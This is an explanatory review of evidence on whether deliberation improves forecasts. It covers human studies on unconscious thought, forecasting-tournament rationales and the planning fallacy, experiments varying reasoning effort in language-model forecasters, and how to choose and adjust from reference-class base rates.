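Nieuwenstein and colleagues also collected 61 published results on choices of this kind. Of these, 45 showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. On average, distraction had a small advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from the smaller and less precise studies. One would expect this pattern if researchers had published lucky results and left unlucky ones unpublished. After a standard correction for such missing results, the advantage fell to 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.14. *A critical review and meta-analysis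 of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) reached the same conclusion about medical decisions by novice and expert clinicians.

However, none of this suggests that deliberation is useful. Half of the 399 students could deliberate for as long as they liked, and they took 23 seconds on average. They chose about as well as those who had to wait three minutes, so thinking longer about the same remembered facts made no detectable difference.

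### How accurate tournament forecasters think and write

Evidence from forecasting tournaments is more favourable to reflection. Mellers and colleagues gave psychological tests to volunteers in the Good Judgment Project and compared the results with the accuracy of 743 people who forecast in both of its first two years. The Cognitive Reflection Test and its extension measure whether people override an obvious but wrong answer. In one question, people are told that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, and must decide whether it follows that roses are flowers. The correct answer is no, even though roses are flowers. Scores on the original test had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.23 for a test of spotting patterns in shapes, about 0.2 for tests of political knowledge, and 0.10 for a questionnaire on open-mindedness, defined as willingness to consider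 evidence against one's own views. Two other measures of thinking style, including whether people saw themselves as having one big idea or many small ones, did not significantly predict accuracy.

These links are weak. Squaring the correlations shows that the pattern test accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy and open-mindedness for about 1%. The links might be stronger among the general public, because the volunteers were unusually alike in ability. Their average score on the Cognitive Reflection Test was close to that of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The pattern test's correlation with accuracy also fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, which may mean that practice helped lower scorers catch up.

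Mellers and colleagues also list two measures of effort among the main predictors of accuracy, the time people spent on a question before forecasting and how often they updated their forecasts. Neither measure isolates the effect of thinking, because a person who keeps a question open for longer may be reading the news rather than thinking, and someone who updates often will pick up more of the events that happen along the way.

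The content of people's explanations is more revealing. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to score the explanations that forecasters gave with their first forecast on each question. One score estimated the probability that an explanation used a comparison class, their term for a reference class. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster speculated that Kim Jong Un craves attention when he feels ignored. Another began to estimate how often such launches happen by noting that the last known one was in 2017.

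Another score, from 1 to 7, measured dialectical complexity, which is how much a writer grapples with opposing considerations. A rationale that often uses "however" scores high. Elaborative complexity, a separate measure, is high when a rationale gives many points in support of a single conclusion, often linked by words like "moreover".

In four years of Good Judgment Project data, with 69,263 rationales, accuracy had a correlation of 0.32 with the use of comparison classes and 0.28 with dialectical complexity. These correlations were weaker among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, at 0.18 and 0.20. In that group, elaborative complexity had a correlation of only 0.11 with accuracy, about the same as word count. More accurate forecasters also wrote less about the future, and in both groups they wrote more about the past.

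The software's comparison-class scores were rough, with a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. They were still more strongly correlated with accuracy than the forecasters' own reports were. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. The ticks had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, less than half that of the software's scores, and the two measures agreed only loosely. This is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people are poor at reporting their own thinking.

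### Whether better reasoning causes better forecasts

A correlation between better rationales and better forecasts doesn't show that writing the rationale improved the forecast. Capable, well-informed people may do both better, or a forecaster may choose a number by instinct and write the explanation afterwards.

Random assignment is more informative. The project randomly assigned people to training and to teams. In the fourth year, it also told some forecasters that it would judge them by how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, not by their accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues estimated how each condition changed what people wrote and how well they forecast. The two middle columns of the table show the sum of each condition's direct effect and the effect of the extra words people wrote.

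| Condition | Extra words per rationale | Rise in comparison-class score (scale 0 to 1) | Rise in dialectical complexity (scale 1 to 7) | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 16 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Teamwork | 9 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Judging people on their rationales | 21 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

All three conditions improved the rationales by about the same amount on these two scores, yet teamwork improved accuracy more than four times as much as judging people on their rationales did. In a direct comparison within the fourth year, trained people who worked alone wrote 62 words on average if the project judged their rationales and 46 if it did not, but their accuracy was practically identical. Trained teams wrote 73 words if judged and 54 if not, and the judged teams were very slightly less accurate. These comparisons leave out people who wrote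 few or very short rationales, so the groups may no longer be perfectly matched. Still, they give good reason to doubt that making people write better explanations is enough to make them forecast better.

The training result, however, is evidence against the idea that explicit reasoning generally harms forecasts. The project randomly assigned some people to training in explicit steps, such as looking for comparable cases and averaging several estimates, and the training improved their accuracy. But the experiment compared two ways of thinking about a question, not thinking with answering at once, because untrained forecasters were also free to reason as much as they liked.

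### Why the experiments and the tournaments disagree

People in the football study had two minutes and nothing to read, while tournament forecasters had months to look things up and change their minds. Yet tournament forecasters did not necessarily think for long. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that some elite forecasters spent more time preparing a talk on a single question than they would spend on a typical question in a tournament with large prizes. A forecaster who spent ten hours on each of 30 questions would need 300 hours. The paid workers' rationales, which the researchers scored, averaged only 73 words. Access to new information probably matters more than extra time, since the students in the car and apartment study gained little from their extra minutes.

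Whether thinking it over helps may depend on how easily the useful evidence can be put into words. Most people can't say exactly why one jam tastes better than another, but the evidence on whether oil will pass a certain price consists largely of figures that a forecaster can write down. An experiment by Payne and colleagues (2008) gives some support for this distinction. In a gambling task where the relevant facts were numbers, people who thought consciously about the choice weighed the information better than those who had been distracted.

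Basketball fits this account less well, because the best evidence there is as easy to state as "they have won more games." The knowledgeable fans in Kiesler's study could presumably have written that, but chose more specific reasons. A useful cue that is easy to put into words therefore helps only if the forecaster thinks of it and gives it more weight than a more appealing story. The tournament's training taught forecasters which cues to look for first, while Halberstadt and Levine asked for any three reasons. This seems to explain the conflicting results better than any general difference between sport and politics, and it agrees with the finding that accurate forecasters mention past cases more often.

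It may also matter whether the reasons are for or against the chosen answer. People who have to justify a choice will mostly list points in its favour, which can make them too sure of it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people became less overconfident when they listed reasons against their chosen answer. Dialectical complexity measures something close to this consideration of opposing reasons, and it predicted accuracy better than elaborative complexity did.

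Knowledge alone does not determine whether reasoning will help a forecaster. The claim that experts should avoid conscious thought rests largely on the football data, and the reanalysis did not support it. Political knowledge went with better forecasts in the tournament, whereas too much basketball knowledge went with worse ones in Kiesler's study. Quick judgments can be good. The MIT Press Reader describes an experiment in which strangers watched ten-second clips of 13 college teachers and rated them on traits such as confidence. Their ratings correlated above 0.7 with those of students who had spent a semester with the teachers. But when the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who made such snap judgments famous, watched videos of couples and guessed which marriages would last, he did no better than chance. Researchers who knew what to look for and inspected the videos carefully reportedly did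 much better. Accurate intuition generally takes practice with feedback, which forecasters of rare political events seldom get.

Another difference is that the basketball and football experiments report the percentage of correct picks, while tournaments score probabilities. Suppose a favourite has a 75% chance of winning, and a fan who was 95% sure lowers her forecast to 75% after listing reasons for doubt. Her expected Brier score improves by 0.04, but she still picks the same team, so an experiment that counts correct picks would record no benefit. Now suppose the favourite has only a 52% chance, and reasoning moves her forecast from 55% to 45%. She now picks the other team, which lowers her chance of being right from 52% to 48% but worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.004.

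Reasoning that mainly makes people less extreme could therefore improve their results in a tournament but look useless or harmful in a contest of picks. Wilson and Schooler found that students' judgments moved towards the middle when they rated every attribute of their courses. They considered this harmful because the students then distinguished less well between good and bad courses. The same shift can help an overconfident forecaster. Such a benefit would also fit the earlier finding that training helped individuals in the Good Judgment Project mainly by reducing noise.

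## When longer reasoning helps or harms language models

Researchers can't stop a person from thinking before answering, but they can compare a language model's answers with and without reasoning, given the same question and articles. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 32B, which the company Eternis trained to forecast.

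### Forcing an immediate answer

The questions were open-ended, such as where a 2025 Champions League match between Rangers and Club Brugge would take place (the correct answer was the Jan Breydel Stadium). Most questions came with passages from about five news articles. The model had to give one answer and a probability that it was correct. Accuracy here means the share of correct answers.

Eternis-Forecaster normally generates a reasoning section of whatever length it needs, then answers. To force an immediate answer, the researchers began the reply themselves with an empty reasoning section and the marker that begins an answer, so the model had to generate the answer next. They collected ten forced answers and ten reasoned answers to each question.

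On 302 test questions, the forced answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer 67% of the time. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. It helped less on two sets of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which were less similar to the model's training questions. The model's stated confidence was almost the same with and without reasoning.

The model also assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the researchers could see how probability was distributed among the answers before reasoning. They measured the spread across the eight most probable answers as −Σ*pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of answer *i*. The spread is 0 when one answer has all the probability and about 2.1 when all eight are equally likely. The researchers then sorted the questions into three equal groups.

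| Spread of the first answers | Correct when forced | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Medium | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

Sarfati and colleagues concluded that reasoning helped only in the middle group, but the group with the highest spread gained just as much. With only about 100 questions in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The three gains also average 3.3 points, more than the 1.9 points reported for the whole set, and rounding cannot explain the gap.

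Reasoning usually strengthened the model's first choice, putting more probability on the leading answer in two thirds of the questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The correct answer was usually missing from the first set of candidates. If a model cannot recall the name of Brugge's stadium and its articles do not mention it, reasoning about the match is unlikely to produce the name.

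Useful articles made a much larger difference. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the forecaster got 86% to 94% of questions right when the articles mentioned the correct answer and 26% to 33% when they did not. Part of this gap may arise because questions whose answers are already in the news are easier.

The smaller model's internal activity before it reasoned also helped predict whether its answer would be correct. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads another model's internal activity, to make this prediction. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a probe that read the model just before it began reasoning ranked the correct one higher about 76% of the time. The confidence the model stated after reasoning did no better and was poorly calibrated, since answers it gave 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time.

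These findings suggest a way to save computing time. The researchers trained a simple classifier that uses the spread of the larger model's first answers to determine whether the model should answer at once or reason. This cut generated text by 30% to 47% and kept accuracy within about one percentage point of the model's accuracy when it always reasoned.

These results come from one specialised family of models. Eternis trained them by rewarding good forecasts, which may have taught them to settle on an answer early. Forcing an answer also puts a model in an unusual situation, and a model trained to answer directly might do better, which would leave even less for reasoning to add. The experiment supplied the articles, so it could not show whether reasoning helps a model decide what to look up. It also provides little evidence about yes-or-no forecasts, where moving from 60% to 80% can change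 the score a lot without changing the preferred answer.

### Thirty-eight ways to ask for a forecast

Schoenegger and colleagues did test yes-or-no forecasts, though on older models. They gave 100 questions from ForecastBench to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. One question was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024, and another was whether a French weather station would be warmer on December 15 than a week earlier. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training cutoffs.

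The researchers tested 37 variations on a control prompt that asked only for a probability. Some told the model to reason step by step, list pros and cons or simulate a debate. Others offered motivation, such as a $100 tip for a perfect forecast. The researchers measured how each variation changed the Brier score relative to the control.

No prompt produced a statistically significant improvement in their main analysis, which accounted for four models having answered the same questions and corrected for testing many prompts. Asking the model in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur improved the score most, by an estimated 0.014. Telling it to start from a base rate and telling it to reason step by step each improved the score by an estimated 0.011.

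A simpler analysis, also planned in advance, was more favourable. After correction, three prompts still beat the control, including the one about 100 similar cases and the one about base rates, while the step-by-step prompt narrowly missed doing so. But this analysis treated every answer as independent, and 100 questions are too few to confirm or rule out a gain of 0.01.

The losses were easier to detect. Two prompts significantly worsened the Brier score in both analyses. The score worsened by 0.030 with "Bayesian reasoning", which told the model to start with a probability and revise it after each new piece of information, and by 0.033 with "propose-evaluate-select", which told the model to write five candidate answers, weigh their strengths and weaknesses, and choose the most promising.

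### What more extreme forecasts cost

Both harmful prompts led to more extreme probabilities. The control forecasts were 13.4 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 17.5 points for propose-evaluate-select and 19.9 for Bayesian reasoning. But extremeness alone cannot explain the worse scores, because the step-by-step forecasts were 17.2 points from 50% and scored slightly better than the control.

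The formula for the break-even condition helps to explain the difference. Treat 50% as the starting forecast, and let *u* be the distance from it, positive for forecasts above 50% and negative for those below. Then

Brier score = 0.25 + E[*u*²] − 2E[*u*(*y* − ½)].

As before, the squared term is the penalty for moving and the last term is the benefit. We can calculate the penalty from the mean and standard deviation that Schoenegger and colleagues report for each prompt's forecasts, and then use the change in the Brier score to find the change in the benefit. The table uses the simple average changes in score, which differ slightly from the estimates in the main analysis. Its figures are approximate because the models refused some questions.

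| Prompt | Cost of distance from 50% | Change in cost | Change in payoff | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.036 | | | |
| Step by step | 0.053 | +0.017 | +0.033 | −0.016 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | 0.051 | +0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.063 | +0.027 | +0.002 | +0.025 |

Bayesian reasoning moved the forecasts much further from 50% with almost no benefit, so nearly all the extra movement was noise. Propose-evaluate-select also moved them further from 50%, and made them less closely related to the outcomes. Step-by-step reasoning moved them away from 50% by about as much as propose-evaluate-select did, but it moved them towards the outcomes often enough to offset the added risk.

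The instructions may explain why. A model that revises its forecast after every piece of information may count the same evidence twice. For example, a model that starts at 30% and doubles the odds after each of two articles moves to 46% and then to 63%, even if both articles report the same speech by a minister and the second adds nothing new. In propose-evaluate-select, the model had to choose one of its five answers, so it could not reduce noise by averaging them. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that these older models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without really working with probabilities.

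Some of the differences between prompts may come from bias. The average control forecast was 45.3%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 43.5%, and the two harmful prompts raised it to about 47%. If only 35% of the events had happened, for example, lowering every forecast by 1.8 points would have improved the Brier score by about 0.003, or about a fifth of the apparent gain from step-by-step reasoning, without making the forecasts any better at showing which events were more likely.

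In a second study on the same 100 questions, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts. Some combined the more successful instructions from the first study, some came from earlier research, and others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools. They also added two models, o1 and o1-mini, that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. None of the prompts significantly improved the score, and one significantly worsened it, by 0.023. That prompt, written by superforecasters, told the model to think of related events and estimate how the odds would change if each one happened.

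Across all the prompts, o1 had an average Brier score of 0.216 and GPT-4o had 0.208, so o1's extra reasoning brought no visible advantage. This is weaker evidence than a comparison within one model, because the two models differ in more than how long they reason. The second study also did not compare direct and reasoned answers from o1, which reasons before answering even when the prompt asks only for a number.

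### Raising and lowering reasoning effort

Many newer models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much text they generate before answering. Researchers can adjust it without changing the prompt.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 questions that resolved in May 2026 on the prediction market Polymarket. In an ordinary search agent, the model's forecasts were markedly less accurate at low effort. Accuracy fell less in the researchers' own scaffold, which makes the model calculate a starting probability and then adjust it.

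This is the best evidence here that a recent general-purpose model can reason too little about a forecast. However, the ordinary agent also ran more searches at higher effort, so its forecasts may have improved because it found more information. The experiment had no condition without reasoning and too few questions to measure small differences between medium and high effort.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, kept the information fixed and asked models from the DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini families to rank 100 US stocks by their expected return over the next five trading days. A simulated portfolio bought the top ten and bet against the bottom ten, paying a trading cost of 0.1% each way. The models chose new stocks on 241 days in 2024, using either numerical data, news that named the companies, or news with the names and other identifying details removed.

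For each model and type of information, Chen and Wang compared low reasoning effort against no reasoning or, for Gemini, against the minimum setting available. Low effort gave higher returns in six of the nine comparisons and lower returns in three, but all nine results were compatible with no effect. The largest estimated gain was 0.06 percentage points a day, for DeepSeek with numerical data. Its 95% interval ran from a loss of 0.07 points to a gain of 0.20, so the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

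The three models' low settings also differ greatly in how much reasoning they allow. The reported totals imply that GPT-5.6 Luna generated only about 90 tokens (typically words or parts of words) of reasoning for each batch of 25 stocks at low effort. DeepSeek generated about 22,000 per batch on average across its low, high and maximum settings. The GPT result therefore provides little evidence about long reasoning.

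DeepSeek provides a better test of long reasoning, because Chen and Wang ran it at all four levels of effort. They repeated each task three times on 48 of the trading days. With company names removed from the news, low effort reduced returns by 0.09 percentage points a day compared with no reasoning, and the 95% interval excluded zero. Maximum effort did not reliably beat no reasoning with any type of information. But in a single run over the full year with the same kind of news, low effort raised returns slightly, so the loss may be specific to those 48 days.

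Repeating the task also showed how much a result can depend on chance. In three runs on the same news with the names removed, low effort changed GPT-5.6 Luna's returns by +0.06, −0.07 and −0.02 percentage points a day. A single run might have made reasoning look clearly helpful or clearly harmful.

Two earlier studies that Chen and Wang discuss reached similar results. Sodha found that models that reasoned before ranking stocks earned no more after costs than models that answered directly. Sitjar turned step-by-step reasoning on and off in a model that traded a fund tracking the S&P 500, and found that it improved neither returns nor calibration overall. These are hard tests because stock prices already reflect most public information. Reasoning may help more on questions that few people have studied.

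### Overconfidence after long reasoning

Reasoning can improve accuracy and still harm calibration. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right and is 65% confident in each one. Its Brier score is 0.0025 for miscalibration plus 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or 0.2425. If reasoning raises its accuracy to 65% but its confidence to 80%, the miscalibration term grows to 0.0225, the other term falls to 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, and the score worsens to 0.25.

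In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied how much Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason, from not at all to a maximum of 24,576 tokens. The model read 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports and guessed whether scientists had given each one low, medium, high or very high confidence.

Without reasoning, the model chose the right label 41.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 45.0% with a reasoning limit of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The early rise is within the margin of error for 300 statements, but the later fall is harder to attribute to chance. In a second task, on how confident scientists were that various substances and exposures cause cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason.

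The model also overstated the scientists' confidence more with longer reasoning. For the climate statements, its average rating was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of reasoning. On the cancer task, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. The model was estimating other people's confidence, so these results don't show that it became worse at judging its own answers. It also wasn't forecasting, because the scientists had already published their ratings.

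When Lacombe and colleagues let the model search the web instead, its accuracy on the climate statements jumped to 88.3%. They took this as evidence that access to information matters more than reasoning. That may be true, but the model could also have found the published labels in its searches, and a forecaster can't look up the answers to questions about future events.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 real forecasting questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. Each model answered yes or no and gave the probability of "yes". OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to extra-high effort, had the worst calibration, and Nel concluded that extended reasoning had made it overconfident.

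The main calibration figure for GPT-5.2 is probably wrong. The model gave a number below 50% only once, so if its numbers were probabilities of "yes", it should have answered "yes" almost every time. It would then have been right about 40% of the time, because 40% of the events happened, but it was right 65.3% of the time. When it answered "no", it must often have given its confidence in "no" instead of the probability of "yes". Comparing the models' average confidence in their chosen answers with their accuracy avoids most of this problem.

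| Model | Answers correct | Average confidence | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were overconfident. The three that Nel describes as using enhanced or extended reasoning had the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy, although they were no less accurate than DeepSeek. But the companies trained these models differently, and the prompt told all five to write out their reasoning before answering. To learn whether extra-high effort made GPT-5.2 overconfident, we would need to compare it with the same model at a lower setting.

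Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a plausible reason why long reasoning might inflate confidence. They argue that a model settles on an answer early and then generates text consistent with it. As supporting text accumulates, the answer looks better established, even if the model has found no new evidence. This would fit He and colleagues' finding that models' stronger beliefs tend to grow stronger as they reason. It also fits the way Eternis-Forecaster concentrated probability on its first choice, although that model's stated confidence hardly changed.

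Hiremath and Hiremath's experiment does not support their argument. They gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, 47 trick questions with four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the result. They report a calibration error of 0.044 for direct answers, yet average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.493. These figures cannot both be right, because calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and that average can never be smaller than the overall gap.

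The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank to 0.245 with the longest reasoning, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Average confidence rose from about 95% to 98%, while accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. This improvement is uncertain because only 42% of all replies in the experiment contained both a usable answer and a usable confidence level, and models may have left out a number more often when their confidence was low.

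### Logic, arithmetic and numerical forecasts

The rise in accuracy from 46% to 74% is much larger than any gain from reasoning on forecasting questions. Many of the trick questions involved counting, sets, spatial relations or logical deduction. Chain of thought first became popular because it helped models with arithmetic and other multi-step problems. Such problems contain all the information needed to solve them, and writing down one result makes the next step easier. The model can also detect a contradiction or check a sum.

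A forecast often depends on facts that are missing from the question, such as what a government privately intends to do. Reasoning can bring out the implications of what a model knows, but it cannot supply those facts. This would explain why Sarfati and colleagues found so little improvement when the first answer was wrong. But a question about whether a price will pass a certain level, like the earlier one about Brent crude oil, depends partly on figures that a model can calculate.

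The need for calculation may also partly explain why GPT-5.4 did badly at low effort in Cao and colleagues' experiment. Their main set of Polymarket questions included 369 about whether a value would pass a threshold. If the smaller set of 90 questions used to compare effort levels was similar, the model may have reasoned too little at low effort to work out the probabilities. Their result would then be a poor guide to how much effort helps on questions about wars or elections.

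The strongest claim that good reasoning goes with accurate forecasts also comes from numerical data. *TFRBench* (2026) tests forecasts of quantities such as electricity demand, traffic, product sales and stock prices, using ten datasets from five fields. A group of AI agents gathers outside information, writes an explanation of what is likely to happen, checks it and links it to the predicted numbers. With this structured reasoning, general language models became competitive with models built to forecast numerical series.

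*TFRBench* also reports that better explanations were strongly associated with more accurate forecasts. As with human rationales, the explanations may not have made the forecasts more accurate, because a model that has learned how holidays affect electricity demand can both explain the effect and predict it. The agents also added outside information such as weather and business events, so some of the benefit probably came from that information. The forecasts were of quantities such as sales, so their accuracy is little evidence of whether reasoning would make a model's probabilities for yes-or-no events better calibrated.

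## Starting from a base rate and adjusting for the case

The Good Judgment Project trained people to look for comparable past cases first. A forecaster using this method chooses a reference class, finds how often the event happened in it, adjusts that rate up or down for whatever is unusual about the present case, and stops. The 20% answer on the China Sea question came from these steps.

The arithmetic is easy. The hard parts are choosing the class and deciding how far to move away from its base rate.

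### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but it was never used.

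Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the team's first approach the inside view, forecasting from the plan and the details of the case. Taking the outside view means forecasting from how similar cases turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique, and that the inside view makes them too optimistic because they base their forecasts on plans and scenarios.

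Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not count it as evidence. Better evidence comes from experiments on the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, not counting four who had still not finished two semesters later. Only 30% finished by their predicted date, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave when told to assume that everything would go as badly as possible. *Backward planning* cites evidence of the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

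In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Plans for the work ahead made up 71% of their thoughts, possible obstacles 3% and past experiences 7%. On average, they were 84% certain they would finish by the time they predicted, but 44% did. Treating those answers as probabilities would give a Brier score of about 0.40. Giving every student a 44% chance would have given a score of 0.25, without any knowledge of the projects.

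Students who expected to take longer still tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 for the theses and 0.81 for the school projects. Discarding the inside view entirely would lose this information, so it makes more sense to keep the students' estimates and lengthen them all.

Buehler and colleagues also tested whether thinking about the past corrects the bias. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment, due in one or two weeks, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group only predicted when they would finish. The second first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. The third did the same, but also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and wrote a plausible story of how that might happen.

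| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling past experience did not reliably help students. Applying it to their predictions removed the bias but brought the predictions no closer to the actual outcomes. Judging from the figures, underestimates fell from about 1.55 days per student to 1.0, while overestimates rose from 0.25 to 0.9. The exercise made students more cautious but did not help identify which of them would be late.

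The students' predictions would have been worse if they had copied their own base rate. They remembered usually finishing about 1.3 days before a deadline, but they finished this assignment nearly four days early on average. Predictions based only on memory would have been about two and a half days too late, a larger bias than the one the experiment was meant to correct. Their earlier assignments may have taken much longer than an hour, which would make them a poor reference class.

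### Which past cases to count

Every case belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can differ. Suppose a student expects to finish an essay in ten days. A forecaster could judge her chances using any of three defensible classes from the planning experiments.

| Reference class | Finished by the predicted time | Time taken ÷ time predicted | Expected time for the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
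| Honours theses | 11 of 37 (30%) | 1.64 | 16 days |
| Schoolwork planned for the coming week | 36 of 97 (37%) | 1.84 | 18 days |
| School projects planned for the next two weeks | 34 of 78 (44%) | 1.18 | 12 days |

The ratios understate the delays, because they leave out work that was still unfinished when the researchers stopped checking.

An essay is long, like a thesis, but its timescale is closer to that of smaller projects. People can argue about such resemblances forever. *Inside outside view* describes a dispute between two people forecasting the effects of the internet, one by comparing it with agriculture and the other with television. Both can claim to be taking the outside view, but it gives them no way to decide which comparison is better.

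A forecaster should first check whether the classes really differ. A rate *b* calculated from *n* cases has a standard error of √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*), which is 7.5 percentage points for the theses and 5.6 for the two-week projects. The 14-point gap between them is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Pooling all three classes gives a rate of 38% (81 of 212).

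If the classes do differ, averaging their rates limits the damage from choosing the wrong one. Suppose the true chance is either 30% or 44%. Picking the wrong one adds 0.02 to the expected Brier score, while answering 37% adds only 0.005 in either case. Averaging helps more when the classes disagree more. If one gives 10% and another 70%, the wrong choice adds 0.36 and the midpoint adds 0.09.

The forecaster can also give more weight to the classes that seem most similar. With half the weight on the two-week projects, 40% on the week's schoolwork and 10% on the theses, the student's chance is 40%. Pooling, averaging and weighting all give answers between 37% and 40%, so they differ much less from each other than from the 84% that students gave themselves.

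When a forecast is for a quantity, its range should be wider if the reference classes disagree. For the essay, the averages of the three classes run from 12 to 18 days. Individual students vary around those averages, so a range meant to contain the answer nine times in ten should be wider than 12 to 18 days.

Narrowing the reference class makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them. A rate of one in four from four cases has a standard error of 22 points, compared with less than 5 for 30 out of 100. Planners of large public works are lucky to have many similar cases. Collins reports in *The outside view* that demand forecasts for rail projects are typically 51% too high. Planners have used researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's database of major projects to adjust cost estimates for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail.

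### How far to adjust

Kahneman describes the base rate as an anchor for further adjustment. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess of her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team, you should guess higher.

For a yes-or-no question, how far a forecaster should move from the base rate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. The forecaster multiplies the odds by this ratio. A 38% chance of finishing the essay on time is odds of 0.61 to 1. Suppose the student already has a full draft, and that having one this early is twice as common among students who finish on time as among those who don't. The odds rise to 1.23 to 1, or a 55% chance.

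Suppose she also says she feels sure of finishing on time. In the think-aloud experiment, students' certainty had no significant relationship with whether they finished on time. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the forecast should hardly change.

People find such details hard to ignore. Collins, in *Additional information*, describes a test in which horse-racing handicappers received increasing numbers of facts about the horses. At one stage they were right 17% of the time and 24% confident. With all 40 facts, they were still right 17% of the time, but their confidence exceeded 30%, which nearly doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy. Collins also cites Oskamp (1965), who gave psychologists increasing amounts of information about a clinical case. Their accuracy soon stopped improving, but their confidence kept rising.

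Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found in three studies that more information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy (*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*). In one of the studies, experts in American college football predicted the results of games (The Health Care Blog, *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not account for how little of the extra information they can use well.

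More knowledge can reduce accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict professional basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score. Half of the participants also saw the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident, but participants who saw them relied less on the statistics, partly because they favored familiar teams, and so predicted less accurately. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped.

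The names could have been useful, since a fan may know that a star player is injured, but they made predictions worse by drawing attention away from better evidence. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports a similar effect when people thought about details of a game before predicting the winner. The details came to mind more readily, so people gave less weight to more predictive information. The same thing probably happened to the basketball experts who had to list three reasons for each pick.

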